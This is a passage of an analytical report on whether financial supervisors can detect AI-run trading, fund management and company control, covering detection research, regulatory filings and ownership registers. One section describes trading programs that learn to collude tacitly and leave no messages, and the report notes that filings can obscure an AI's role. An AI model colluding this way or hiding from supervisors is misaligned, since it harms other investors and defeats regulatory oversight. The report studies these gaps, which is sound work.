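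According to the paper, the cut-offs might need adjusting for other markets. Later work using a clustering method that doesn't need cut-offs supported the paper's overall findings.

These categories describe an account's role in the market, which is a poor guide to whether a person or a program runs it. The sell order that regulators linked to the crash came from a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Under the researchers' rules, an account that sold this way would count as a fundamental seller, and so would a pension fund whose trader entered every order by hand.

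### Working out what a trader wants

*Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a trader's actions to rewards that would make them sensible. If a trader keeps selling whenever its inventory grows, even at a small loss, the method might infer that the trader puts a high value on keeping its inventory small. In a simulated E-mini market, the method distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy.

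Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, used a month of real E-mini order records, including cancellations. They described each moment with five variables. Four measured the balance between buy and sell orders at different prices, and the fifth was the trader's inventory. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. The method used a trader's orders to estimate how much the trader valued each available action in each situation. It allowed for traders who don't always act the same way and for situations missing from the records.

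In the main test, Yang and colleagues took ten of the busiest accounts and divided each one's activity into 80 two-hour samples. For every pair of accounts, they trained a classifier on 60 samples and tested whether it could identify which account had produced each of 20 others. It was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for an older linear version of the method and 50% for random guessing.

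The 96.5% figure measures how well the classifier could tell apart two accounts it had already seen, not how well it could detect algorithms or AI. The figure is also probably slightly too high, because some of the two-hour samples overlapped by an hour and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. The classifier could therefore have trained on part of the same trading it was tested on.

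Telling accounts apart could still help a supervisor. If it suspected that a program it had already investigated was now trading through another account, it could compare the two accounts' inferred goals.

Trading styles also change. When Yang and colleagues applied the Flash Crash categories to about 120 busy accounts, only 36% stayed in the same category for all four weeks. Some high-frequency traders behaved like opportunistic traders for short periods. The researchers had no true labels for these accounts, so they judged the disputed cases from charts of trading volumes and closing positions.

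### How language models trade in experiments

A test for language models would work only if they trade differently from people and conventional programs, and keep doing so when the news or their instructions change. Experiments from 2026 give some evidence that they trade differently, but much less that the difference lasts through such changes.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 trading experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. In theory, they should have settled on a price of $2.00 and six trades a round. Human traders came close to this within five rounds, but none of the three models fully matched them.

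The models mostly improved on the best standing offer by a single cent, but they differed in when they accepted the other side's price. Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept it when the gap between the best bid and offer was still about 50 cents, while GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap had almost closed. As a result, GPT-5.4's markets averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round. When a smaller version of GPT-5.4 was selling, more than 90% of its improvements were one-cent steps, but when it was buying, nearly 40% exceeded 25 cents.

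An analyst could probably tell these models apart in this experiment. In a real market, a conventional program can also improve prices by the smallest possible step, so that habit wouldn't show that a language model was trading. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also reports that models varied in how aggressively they traded when they judged a price to be wrong. That is a difference of degree, and people and conventional programs presumably vary in the same way.

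The models resemble people in other respects. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated markets with 14 language models. The models tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, a well-known human bias called the disposition effect. They also expected recent price trends to continue. They acted on their own forecasts more consistently than human investors typically do, but measuring this required the forecasts as well as the trades, and a supervisor normally has only the trades. Instructions written to strengthen or weaken particular biases also changed the size of price bubbles in the simulated markets, so a model's behaviour depends partly on its user's prompt.

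Small changes in how news is presented can affect AI trading as much as the choice of model. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran a simulated market with five agents from each of three families of small open-weight models. Given a plain factual announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities. Given an explanatory version, they traded at 75%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

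The researchers then tested six new events twice, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts and changing the wording each time. The same model families gained and lost share both times in only three of the six events. A classifier that learned to recognise Mistral from one set of announcements might therefore fail on another.

Agents can also adapt their strategies by drawing on a memory of earlier episodes, according to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026). Many AI systems never place an order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes agents that decide whether to buy, hold or sell from agents that only search for signals that predict prices. If conventional software trades on those signals, the habits found in these experiments may not appear in its trades.

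### Estimating AI use across many traders

Some researchers look for AI's influence on trading as a whole. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much investment companies rely on generative AI. According to Goyal (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, it uses two regressions for each fund and quarter to explain changes in the fund's holdings since the previous quarter. The first uses ordinary information about the shares, and the second adds a score for each share based on ChatGPT's output. If the second explains the fund's purchases and sales much better, the fund may be using ChatGPT or something similar.

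By this measure, hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Hedge funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund earned no extra return from using it. A survey of fund managers supported the measure.

This method works much less well for a single fund. Adding even a useless variable to a regression makes it fit at least slightly better. With 50 shares and five other variables that explain 20% of the changes in holdings, a column of random numbers would explain nearly two percentage points more on average. These chance improvements largely cancel out when researchers compare hundreds of funds before and after 2022, but a supervisor looking at one fund couldn't easily tell a chance improvement from light use of ChatGPT.

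A fund's trades can also match ChatGPT's output without the fund using it. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared trading with AI-generated sentiment about companies. Retail trades began to match the AI's sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, but the trades of short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had already matched it for years. The researchers took this as a sign that short sellers already had machine learning tools. That is plausible, but skilled human analysts might have reached the same conclusions from the same news.

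#### When ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages are better evidence of causation because they remove the tool without changing the news. In the retail study, trades matched AI sentiment less closely when ChatGPT was down. Lin and colleagues at Singapore Management University found that outages cut trading volume by roughly 10% of its average level. The Financial Stability Board has cited their work as an example of how to study AI's effect on markets.

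Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) looks at retail trades in five-minute intervals. A share averaged about 65 retail trades per interval, and about four fewer during a ChatGPT outage. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and placebo outages had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that some retail investors use ChatGPT when they trade. But a count that falls from 65 to 61 doesn't reveal who would have made the four missing trades. Those investors may only have wanted a summary of the news before making up their own minds. An AI-run account that uses a different company's model might have traded throughout. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic deal with part of this problem by studying outages at three providers, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*

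A supervisor with account-level records could check whether a particular account stops trading whenever one AI provider is down. If an account normally trades in 19 hours out of 20 but is silent during five separate one-hour outages, coincidence is very unlikely. But an account that trades in only one hour out of ten has a 59% chance of being silent during all five outages anyway. Even for the busy account, the supervisor would learn only that its trading depends on the service in some way. The AI might choose the investments, or it might just translate foreign news for a person who chooses them.

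#### No common pattern among AI funds

Evidence suggests that AI-run funds do not all trade alike, so a supervisor may not be able to find them by looking for a cluster of similar funds. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. It identified the AI funds from regulatory disclosures, labour market data and descriptions of their strategies, not from their trades.

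### How many flagged accounts would really be AI-run?

Suppose someone did build a fairly good test, which catches 90% of AI-run accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a supervisor ran it on 10,000 accounts, the results would depend heavily on how common AI-run accounts were:

| | If 1% of accounts are AI-run | If 5% of accounts are AI-run |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run accounts | 100 | 500 |
| AI-run accounts flagged | 90 | 450 |
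| Other accounts flagged by mistake | 495 | 475 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are AI-run | 15% | 49% |

If 1% of accounts were AI-run, more than five in six flagged accounts would be false alarms, because ordinary accounts would far outnumber AI-run ones. For 90% of flagged accounts to be AI-run, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of ordinary accounts. Even if a test classified both kinds of account correctly 96.5% of the time, matching the best result on E-mini accounts, only about 22% of the accounts it flagged would be AI-run.

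The list would still help regulators decide whom to question first, since it would cut 10,000 accounts to 585 and keep most of the AI-run ones. It would be weak grounds for accusing anyone. A second test with the same error rates would raise the AI-run share of flagged accounts from 15% to 77%, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two tests based on the same trades would probably misclassify many of the same accounts, so the second test would work better if it used something other than trading data.

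All these error rates are hypothetical. To measure real ones, a supervisor would need a large set of accounts labelled as AI-run or not, and no such public set exists. Trading records don't show which programs use AI, and the published surveys of AI adoption are largely anonymous.

A supervisor could build its own labelled dataset by asking a sample of firms which of their algorithms use AI and linking the answers to their trades. This seems feasible in the EU, where many reports already include a code for each algorithm. However, firms that disclose their use of AI may trade differently from those that don't. The labels would also become outdated quickly, since a classifier trained on last year's models might not recognise newer ones.

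### What surveillance systems look for

Supervisors' surveillance systems mostly look for prohibited conduct. One alert might flag an account that rarely trades but bought a company's shares two days before a takeover bid. Another might flag trades in which the same person was both buyer and seller, which create a false impression of activity. A third might flag a trader who places large sell orders, buys at the lower price they cause, and then cancels the sell orders.

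None of these alerts depends on whether a person or an AI placed the orders. This is sensible, since the harm to other investors is the same. But it also means that lawful trading by an AI is no reason for an alert, however much money the AI controls. If an AI breaks the rules and triggers an alert, the alert leads investigators to an account or a firm, and they then have to find out what made the decision.

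The Shanghai Stock Exchange comes closer to checking how a program trades, because it compares investors' trading with the strategies they reported. The comparison could expose a fund that reported a slow strategy but sent thousands of orders a minute. It would be much less likely to expose one that replaced its stock-picking formula with a language model and traded about as often as before.

Some offences also depend on intent. US futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. With a human trader, investigators can look for intent in emails and chat messages, but a learning algorithm might develop a harmful strategy that nobody at the firm wanted or discussed.

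### Collusion without messages

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several speculators had private information about an asset's value. Each speculator was a program that learned by trial and error which trades earned the most. The programs learned to make larger profits than they would under competition, even though they didn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate.

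When a speculator knows that an asset is too cheap, the more it buys, the more the price rises and the less it makes on each unit. If several speculators have the same information, they would all earn more if they all bought cautiously, but each has an incentive to buy more than the others. The programs overcame this incentive in two ways.

One is a price trigger, where the programs trade cautiously as long as the price moves about as much as expected. A larger move suggests that one of them has traded heavily, so they all trade aggressively for a while, which eliminates their extra profit. They learn that trading heavily isn't worth that loss. This works when others do little random trading, because the programs can then infer each other's behaviour from the price. It also requires many investors who don't respond to information about the asset's value.

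In other conditions, the programs trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn, which the paper calls over-pruning bias. For example, an aggressive trade might make $10 on average but vary a lot, and a program might lose $20 the first time it tries one. The program then estimates that aggressive trades lose money, so it rarely tries another and doesn't correct the estimate. A program that gets lucky keeps trading aggressively, and its estimate soon falls to the true average. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs drift towards caution. When they all share this bias, they all profit from it, though none of them is responding to the others.

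A search of the firms' messages would find nothing in either case. With a price trigger, a supervisor could at least look for retaliation by testing the programs in a simulated market and checking whether they trade more aggressively after one of them stops cooperating. Over-pruning involves no retaliation, and the trades would look cautious, which is normal for an investor who doesn't want to move the price.

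It is also unclear what a supervisor could do about it. Knowledge at Wharton quotes the researchers as saying that the programs can collude without the explicit coordination that breaks antitrust rules. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this isn't collusion without agreement or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, and punishing a firm for trading cautiously would be hard to justify, but other investors would still get worse prices.

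#### Would it happen in a real market?

The simulation is much simpler than a real market. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes it as an endlessly repeated version of a standard 1985 model, with results taken after the programs have finished learning. The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Real markets may change before such programs finish learning, and a new competitor could enter and trade aggressively.

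Real firms also use more varied systems than the simulations do. The AFM found no reinforcement learning at the four Dutch trading firms it questioned in 2022, though ESMA has since seen firms use it to produce trading signals. AI hedge funds' returns were also found to move together less than those of other funds, which is mildly reassuring because over-pruning matters most when many traders share the same bias. I think the simulations show convincingly that this kind of collusion is possible, but they give little evidence of how common it is.

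Before a supervisor could treat a high price as evidence that language models are colluding, it would have to know what price the same models reach when they are not. Some researchers have treated high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues saw one-cent steps throughout their experiment, and prices often missed the competitive level, even though nobody had set the models up to collude. In the last round, Gemini's trades averaged $2.24 and GPT-5.4's $1.82, against a competitive price of $2.00.

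## What do fund registrations and filings reveal about who runs the money?

A fund manager has to file several documents that name the people who own and direct the business and describe what the fund holds. The manager knows whether a person or a model picks the fund's investments, but very few of the questions in these documents concern how the manager chooses them, and the US and EU forms have no specific question about AI.

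Suppose Marie Roy, the imaginary portfolio manager, leaves her firm and raises $200 million for a hedge fund that trades shares. A language model picks every share, and Roy approves everything it proposes.

### Starting a fund in the United States

Roy would typically set up a limited partnership to hold the investors' money and a separate company to manage it. Within 15 days of the first sale to an investor, the fund must file Form D, a public notice that it is raising money privately. The form lists the fund, its executive officers, directors and promoters, and anyone paid to find investors. It also states the amount raised and that the fund is a hedge fund. Roy's name would appear, but Form D does not ask about the investment strategy, and the fund does not need the SEC's approval.

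Her management company must also register with the SEC as an investment adviser, using Form ADV. The form lists the company's owners and senior officers, including a chief compliance officer. For each private fund, it gives its size, its type and the names of outside firms such as the auditor and the prime broker, which lends to the fund and handles its trades.

The second part of Form ADV is a public brochure in plain English, in which an adviser must describe its methods of analysis, its investment strategies and their main risks. The brochure for Roy's fund should mention the language model, because leaving it out would probably mislead investors about how the fund works. But Roy's firm chooses the wording, and "We use quantitative and fundamental analysis, supported by technology" could describe either a model that picks every share or an analyst who uses a spreadsheet.

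In 2017, SEC staff gave more specific advice to robo-advisers, which manage clients' accounts online. They suggested that these firms disclose that an algorithm manages the accounts and how much people are involved. The advice was not a rule, and it was not written for hedge funds.

Advisers must also prepare a supplement about individual staff who make investment decisions for clients, describing their education, experience and disciplinary history. They give it to clients and keep a copy, but don't file it with the SEC. The supplement is for "supervised persons", such as partners and employees, so it could describe Roy but not her model.

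### Form PF and computer-driven trading

The SEC's *Form PF*, a confidential form that advisers use to report private funds' borrowing, investments and risks to regulators, contains the most direct question about automated decisions in any of these US filings. Question 21 of the version currently in use requires advisers to estimate what percentage of a hedge fund's net assets they managed using high-frequency strategies.

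The question covers strategies in which decisions to buy or sell are "primarily based on algorithmic responses to intraday price action" and the amount traded during the day is generally much larger than the overnight change in position. It excludes algorithms that only execute trades. Unusually, it therefore concerns the investment decision as well as the execution.

Roy would still answer 0%, because her model reads company accounts and holds shares for weeks, so it doesn't respond to price movements during the day. A ten-line program that responded to those movements and traded heavily enough could justify an answer of 100%.

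Few hedge funds report any high-frequency trading. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 show that 8,949 funds answered 0%, 52 answered above 0% but below 26%, and nine gave a higher figure. Many of the best-known high-frequency firms trade their own money and so don't file Form PF, which may partly explain the low numbers.

The answers are also estimates, and a few funds can greatly change the totals. In late 2023, the number of funds reporting 26% or more fell from 12 to 11, but their combined net assets fell from $74 billion to $13 billion. One very large fund that revised its answer or stopped filing could account for nearly all of that drop.

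Form PF also lists investment strategies. Managed futures funds, which trade mainly in futures, must choose between "fundamental" and "quantitative", but the quantitative label, like China's strategy categories, doesn't separate AI from simple formulas. Equity funds have no quantitative option, so Roy would probably select "Equity, Long/Short" (buying some shares and betting against others), as would a manager who picked every share personally.

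#### A question that may disappear

The SEC and the CFTC adopted a longer version of Form PF in February 2024, but advisers don't have to use it yet. On 31 August 2026, the agencies moved the compliance date from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027, as Latham & Watkins explained in *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date* (2026). It was the fourth delay, according to Finance Magnates' *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*.

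The delays have kept the high-frequency question in use. In the SEC's amended *Form PF*, the section for all hedge funds has no such question between the items on the fund's strategies and those on its borrowing and counterparties. A marked-up copy from the law firm Akin Gump shows none in the rest of that section either.

The agencies may scale back Form PF before anyone has to use the new version. In April 2026, the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion. Almost half of current filers, including Roy's firm with its $200 million, would no longer have to file.

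The proposal would also raise the threshold for large hedge fund advisers' more detailed reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. It would remove a question on how much funds trade each month, which could have given regulators another sign of very fast trading.

The agencies estimate that Form PF would still cover more than 90% of the private fund assets that advisers now report. That coverage is useful for spotting threats to the whole financial system, since a few giant funds matter more than hundreds of small ones. It is less useful for finding AI-run funds, which may well be small. The funds that ESMA classed as AI-driven averaged roughly €15–20 million each, although most were retail funds.

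### Form 13F: a list of shares

Investment managers with discretion over at least $100 million of certain US-listed securities must publish their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. If Roy's model bought a share on 2 January and still held it on 31 March, the public might not find out until mid-May. If it sold the share on 30 March, the purchase would never appear on the form.

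Form 13F also leaves out short positions and most derivatives. Researchers can still use it to track a fund's holdings from quarter to quarter, but the form has no field for the reason behind a purchase.

The law behind the form separates making a decision from being responsible for it. A person has "investment discretion" over an account if they are authorised to decide what it buys and sells, or if they actually make those decisions while someone else is responsible for them. The second case sounds much like Roy's model, but in US securities law a "person" is a human being, a company or a government body, so the model can't have investment discretion. Roy's firm would file the form and report sole discretion.

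### Starting the same fund in Europe

If Roy set up in Paris instead, she would probably need permission first. The Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) requires managers to get authorisation from their national supervisor once their funds exceed €100 million, or €500 million if the funds don't borrow and investors can't withdraw for at least five years. Smaller managers can usually just register, which involves identifying themselves and their funds and describing their strategies.

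An applicant for authorisation must identify the people who will direct the business and anyone with a substantial ownership stake. It must also explain how it is organised, what strategies its funds will follow and which tasks it will delegate to other firms. At least two people must direct the business. Under changes that EU countries had to adopt by April 2026, these people must work for it full time and live in the EU.

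The supervisor checks that these people have a good reputation and enough experience with the fund's strategies. In Roy's case, it would examine her record of picking shares, although she no longer picks them. The directive does not require a similar check of the model's record.

The recent changes also require the application to describe the human and technical resources that support the people in charge. That description is probably where an EU manager would be most likely to mention its AI. An official who read that a €200 million fund had two directors, no analysts and a large computing budget would have good reason to ask how the fund chose its investments.

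Britain has kept much of this system and goes further in its rules for individual staff. The FCA must approve a firm's senior managers in advance, and the firm must certify each year that certain other employees are fit for their jobs, including those responsible for approving the use of a trading algorithm. This gives the FCA someone to question about the program, but the certification doesn't show whether that person approved a simple execution tool or a language model.

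### Regular reports under AIFMD

Once the fund is running, its manager reports to the national supervisor every quarter, half-year or year, depending mainly on size. The reports follow templates in Annex IV of a supplementary EU regulation. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, at least some of the reporting duties also apply to small managers and to non-European managers that market funds in Europe.

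Better Regulation's *Annex IV Reporting templates* shows that the manager's report covers its main markets, main instruments and total assets under management. A separate report on each fund includes its strategy, largest exposures and the main instruments it trades. Britain's version of the template, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2012), has the same broad structure. A manager could complete these reports accurately without mentioning a model.

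In Europe, national supervisors can choose whether to collect data on funds' high-frequency trading. ESMA's *Collection of information for the effective monitoring of systemic risk* (2021), an opinion addressed to these supervisors, suggests that they also collect the number of trades each fund makes using high-frequency algorithmic techniques, and the value of its purchases and sales. A supervisor could use these figures to find funds that trade very quickly, but Roy's fund would again report zero.

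#### When another firm manages the portfolio

The authorised manager of a European fund might not be the firm that chooses its investments. A Luxembourg company, for example, could be legally responsible for a fund but delegate management of the portfolio to a firm in London or New York. A supervisor would then have to look at the delegate to find out who or what picks the shares.

The revised directive will require EU fund managers to report who they delegate portfolio management to, how much of the portfolio each delegate manages, and how many full-time-equivalent staff they employ themselves for day-to-day portfolio management. Very low staffing at a fund that manages its own portfolio could be a useful clue that an AI is making the decisions, though a fund that tracks an index might need few people too.

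An outside AI model probably wouldn't count as a delegate. Under AIFMD, a firm that takes over portfolio management should normally be licensed to manage assets, and AI companies generally aren't. Roy's firm would say it manages the portfolio itself and uses the model as a tool.

The AI company might also appear in a fund manager's register of contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on technology risks in finance, requires authorised fund managers to keep this register, but exempts small registered managers. Supervisors can use it to see which firms depend on the same supplier. However, a contract for a language model could support share picking, customer emails or both.

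### One template for European funds

In May 2026, ESMA's *Final Report on the integrated collection of funds’ data* proposed a single reporting template for investment funds. The template is separate from ESMA's "report once" plan for trades. Until recently the EU had no common system of regular supervisory reporting for UCITS retail funds, so requirements varied from country to country.

Managers would still report to their national supervisor, but the data would go into a central EU hub that other authorities could use. The template would have modules, so a simple share fund wouldn't have to answer every question meant for a heavily indebted hedge fund. A common data dictionary would give each item the same meaning in every country.

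The reports would cover what a fund trades and where, its exposures and borrowing, how easily it could sell its investments, the results of stress tests, and any delegation of portfolio management. ESMA's description of the required information doesn't include AI or whether a person or a program chooses investments. The technical standards could add more specific questions, but ESMA isn't proposing to change the directives that set out what funds must report.

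Any new question would also take years to produce data. ESMA planned to consult on the standards later in 2026 and finish them by April 2027, according to Linklaters' *ESMA sets out proposals for integrated funds data reporting*. The new reporting system should start in the first half of 2029 if ESMA gets the money to build it.

The emphasis so far is on reducing duplication. A-Team Insight's *ESMA Pushes 'Report Once' Model for EU Reporting* predicts that firms will make fewer overlapping submissions but face higher standards for consistent data. Better data could help even if filings don't ask about AI. If supervisors learned from an inspection that several funds used the same model, they could compare those funds' holdings across countries much more easily than today.

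### Who doesn't have to file

Most of these filings exist to protect outside investors or to monitor large funds. A vehicle that is small, foreign or without outside investors can lawfully avoid many of them.

- **Small advisers.** In the US, an adviser that manages only private funds, with less than $150 million in total, can usually avoid full registration. It files a shorter Form ADV without the brochure, so its public filings needn't describe its methods at all. It doesn't file Form PF.
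- **Family offices.** A firm that manages only one family's money, and is owned and controlled by that family, doesn't have to register as an adviser in the US or file Forms ADV and PF. AIFMD doesn't generally cover family investment vehicles either, because they don't raise money from outside investors.
- **Proprietary trading firms.** These firms trade with their own money and have no clients, so the rules for fund managers don't apply. Some need a licence as a broker or an investment firm because of how they trade.
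- **Offshore vehicles.** An adviser based outside the US can leave a foreign fund out of Form PF if the fund wasn't offered in the US and had no American investors. In the EU, the fund-level reports don't cover non-EU funds that nobody markets there.

US data can include funds registered offshore, because coverage also depends on where the adviser is located. A Cayman fund run from New York would normally be included, but one run from Singapore for Asian investors might not be. In early 2025, Form PF covered 3,202 single-strategy hedge funds based outside the US, with $2.3 trillion in net assets, and 3,589 based in the US, with $1.7 trillion.

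Offshore structures leave a gap in European reporting. Hedge funds often collect money through several "feeder" funds, which pass it to a "master" fund that does the trading. If the master is outside the EU and nobody markets it there, the manager may have to report in detail on the feeder but not on the master. ESMA has encouraged national supervisors to ask for the master's data when both funds have the same manager.

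A family office or trading firm that qualifies for these exemptions must still file Form 13F if it holds enough US-listed shares, and it may have to register as a large trader if it trades heavily. But if Roy's model managed only her own $20 million, she wouldn't have to file any of the fund reports described here.

### Archegos: $160 billion without a fund filing

Archegos Capital Management, the New York family office of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, showed how large a position could grow outside these filings. Between March 2020 and March 2021, its capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion. Because it borrowed heavily, its positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion.

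Archegos held most of these positions through total return swaps, under which banks passed on the shares' gains and losses. For example, to get exposure to $100 million of shares in ViacomCBS, a media company, Archegos could give a bank $20 million as security. The bank would usually buy the shares to protect itself, so the bank, not Archegos, would own them and list them in its Form 13F.

Archegos didn't file Form PF because it was a family office. Its swaps didn't have to be reported on Form 13F and generally didn't trigger the duty to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a company. Archegos spread its trades across several banks and misled them about its other positions, so none of them saw the full risk.

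In late March 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price fell by more than half within a week. Archegos couldn't meet the banks' demands for more money, so the banks sold the shares they held. They lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura.

No AI was involved, and regulators already knew of Hwang. The SEC had sued him over insider trading in 2012, and he and his former hedge fund had paid $44 million to settle. Regulators knew he controlled Archegos but lacked complete, timely information about its holdings.

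Form PF might not have solved this even if Archegos had been required to file it. Large hedge fund advisers have 60 days after each quarter to file, so Archegos's report for the first quarter of 2021 would have been due on 30 May, two months after it collapsed. The SEC introduced faster reports of certain emergencies in 2023, but the CFTC and SEC have now proposed dropping the reports of a fund's failure to meet demands for more collateral.

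Regulators now have better data on swaps. Since November 2021, US rules have required swaps on individual shares to be reported to central databases, which could help regulators add up a client's positions at different banks. The SEC also proposed requiring public reports of very large swap positions, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Neither measure would show whether a person or an AI chose the positions.

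### Is a named manager enough?

The best argument for the present system is that supervisors need someone they can hold to account. They can question, fine or ban a manager, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against Hwang, whom a jury convicted of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Punishing a model would achieve nothing, and a manager who could blame the model might supervise it less carefully.

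Rules based on responsibility also last longer than rules about particular technologies. Answers to surveys of AI use depend heavily on what counts as AI, and a badly worded question on Form PF could produce equally confusing data.

Roy, who approves everything her model proposes, is a hard test of this argument. Most of her filings would be the same if she did the work herself:

| Filing | If Roy picks every share | If the model picks and Roy approves |
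|---|---|---|
| Form D | Names Roy | Names Roy |
| Form ADV, list of owners and officers | Names Roy | Names Roy |
| Form ADV, brochure | Describes her research | Should describe the model, in the firm's own words |
| Form PF | Equity long/short, 0% high-frequency | Equity long/short, 0% high-frequency |
| Form 13F | Her firm has sole discretion | Her firm has sole discretion |
| Annex IV reports | Strategy, instruments and risks | Strategy, instruments and risks |

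All the entries in the right-hand column could be true. Roy runs the business, and her firm has legal authority over the portfolio. The filings identify who is responsible for the trades, but a reader could easily assume that Roy also chose them.

This works fairly well for accountability. Roy and her firm answer for the trades whether or not she chose them, which gives her a reason to check the model's proposals. The arrangement works less well for offences that require intent, and it does little to prevent harm if she approves trades without reading them, since supervisors may not find out until something has gone wrong.

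Managers' names are much less useful for monitoring risks across many funds because, like the algorithm codes in European trade reports, they don't show when several funds rely on the same model.

Form ADV names each private fund's auditor, so the SEC can find every fund that depends on the same one. It can't do the same for AI models. In 2022 the SEC proposed that registered advisers also list the outside firms they rely on for important functions, including portfolio management. That list might have included some AI suppliers, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

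## Could a company ownership register show that an AI is in control?

A supervisor who traces a trade report or fund filing to a company will often check an ownership register next. Governments created these registers of beneficial owners mainly to stop criminals from hiding money behind companies, and under the main rules only a human can be a beneficial owner. A company that takes all its decisions from an AI would appear under a person's name or declare that it has no beneficial owner. In the United States, it probably wouldn't have to report anything.

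### How the rules find an owner

The international standard on company ownership is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), a 2022 revision requires countries to make sure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners.

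FATF's method has three steps. The first is to look for people with a large enough ownership stake, the second is to look for people who control the company in some other way, and the third, if nobody has been found, is to name a senior manager. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, sets out each step in detail.

Under the regulation, anyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of a company's shares or voting rights is a beneficial owner. Suppose Marie Roy owns 10% of a trading company directly. She also owns half of a holding company that owns another 40% of the trading company. Her indirect stake is 50% × 40% = 20%, so she has 30% in total and must appear in the register.

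Britain requires *more than* 25%, as does the EU directive that the regulation will replace. Four equal partners, with 25% each, would therefore all count as owners under the new EU rule, but their shares alone would not qualify any of them in Britain.

The second step is to look for control "via other means", which the regulation defines as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company. A company has to do this even if it has already found someone with a 25% stake. The right to appoint most of the board always counts. Family relationships, informal agreements and nominee arrangements (where one person acts on another's instructions) may also count.

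If neither step produces a name, or the company seriously doubts the names it has, it must tell the register that it has no beneficial owner or couldn't determine one, and explain why. It must also give its senior managers' details. The new regulation distinguishes these managers from beneficial owners. The older directive counts them as beneficial owners, so someone reading the register could mistake a hired manager for the person who owns or controls the company.

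Britain's public register doesn't use the senior manager step. A company with no "person with significant control" reports that it has none, and its directors appear in a separate list.

### Why the answer has to be a human being

EU law defines a beneficial owner as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls" a company or similar arrangement, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A natural person is a human being. FATF's definition also uses "natural person", while the British Companies Act 2006 and the American Corporate Transparency Act use "individual". Some registers can list a company as a link in the chain of ownership, but the search for the beneficial owner is supposed to end with a human.

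The control test would fit an AI fairly well if it didn't require a person. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), from the British registrar Companies House, gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family business "but still approves major financial or strategic decisions". This relative belongs in the register even without owning shares. If the family replaced the relative with a language model and followed its answers just as faithfully, there would be no person to register in that role.

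The rules on nominees have the same limit. CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, says a nominee director is never the beneficial owner, so an investigator has to look for the "nominator" who gives the instructions. It defines a nominator as an individual, a group or a legal person. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), guidance from a Caribbean financial regulator, uses the same definition and says the search should establish which natural person the nominee ultimately acts for. A director who takes instructions only from software isn't a nominee under this definition. American law is even more explicit, because it excludes a nominee from the definition of beneficial owner only if the nominee acts for "another individual".

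Someone wrote the AI's instructions, pays for it and can switch it off. If that person can use the AI to impose decisions on the company, they arguably control the company by other means, and the register should name them. Investigators would then need to find out who can change the AI's instructions, which ownership filings don't cover. The AI's supplier is much less likely to count as the controller. It could withdraw the AI or change how it behaves, but the supplier of any important software has similar power.

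#### A different test for funds

The EU regulation has a separate test for investment funds. A fund's beneficial owners are the people who hold at least 25% of its units, who can "define or influence" its investment policy, or who control its activities in some other way.

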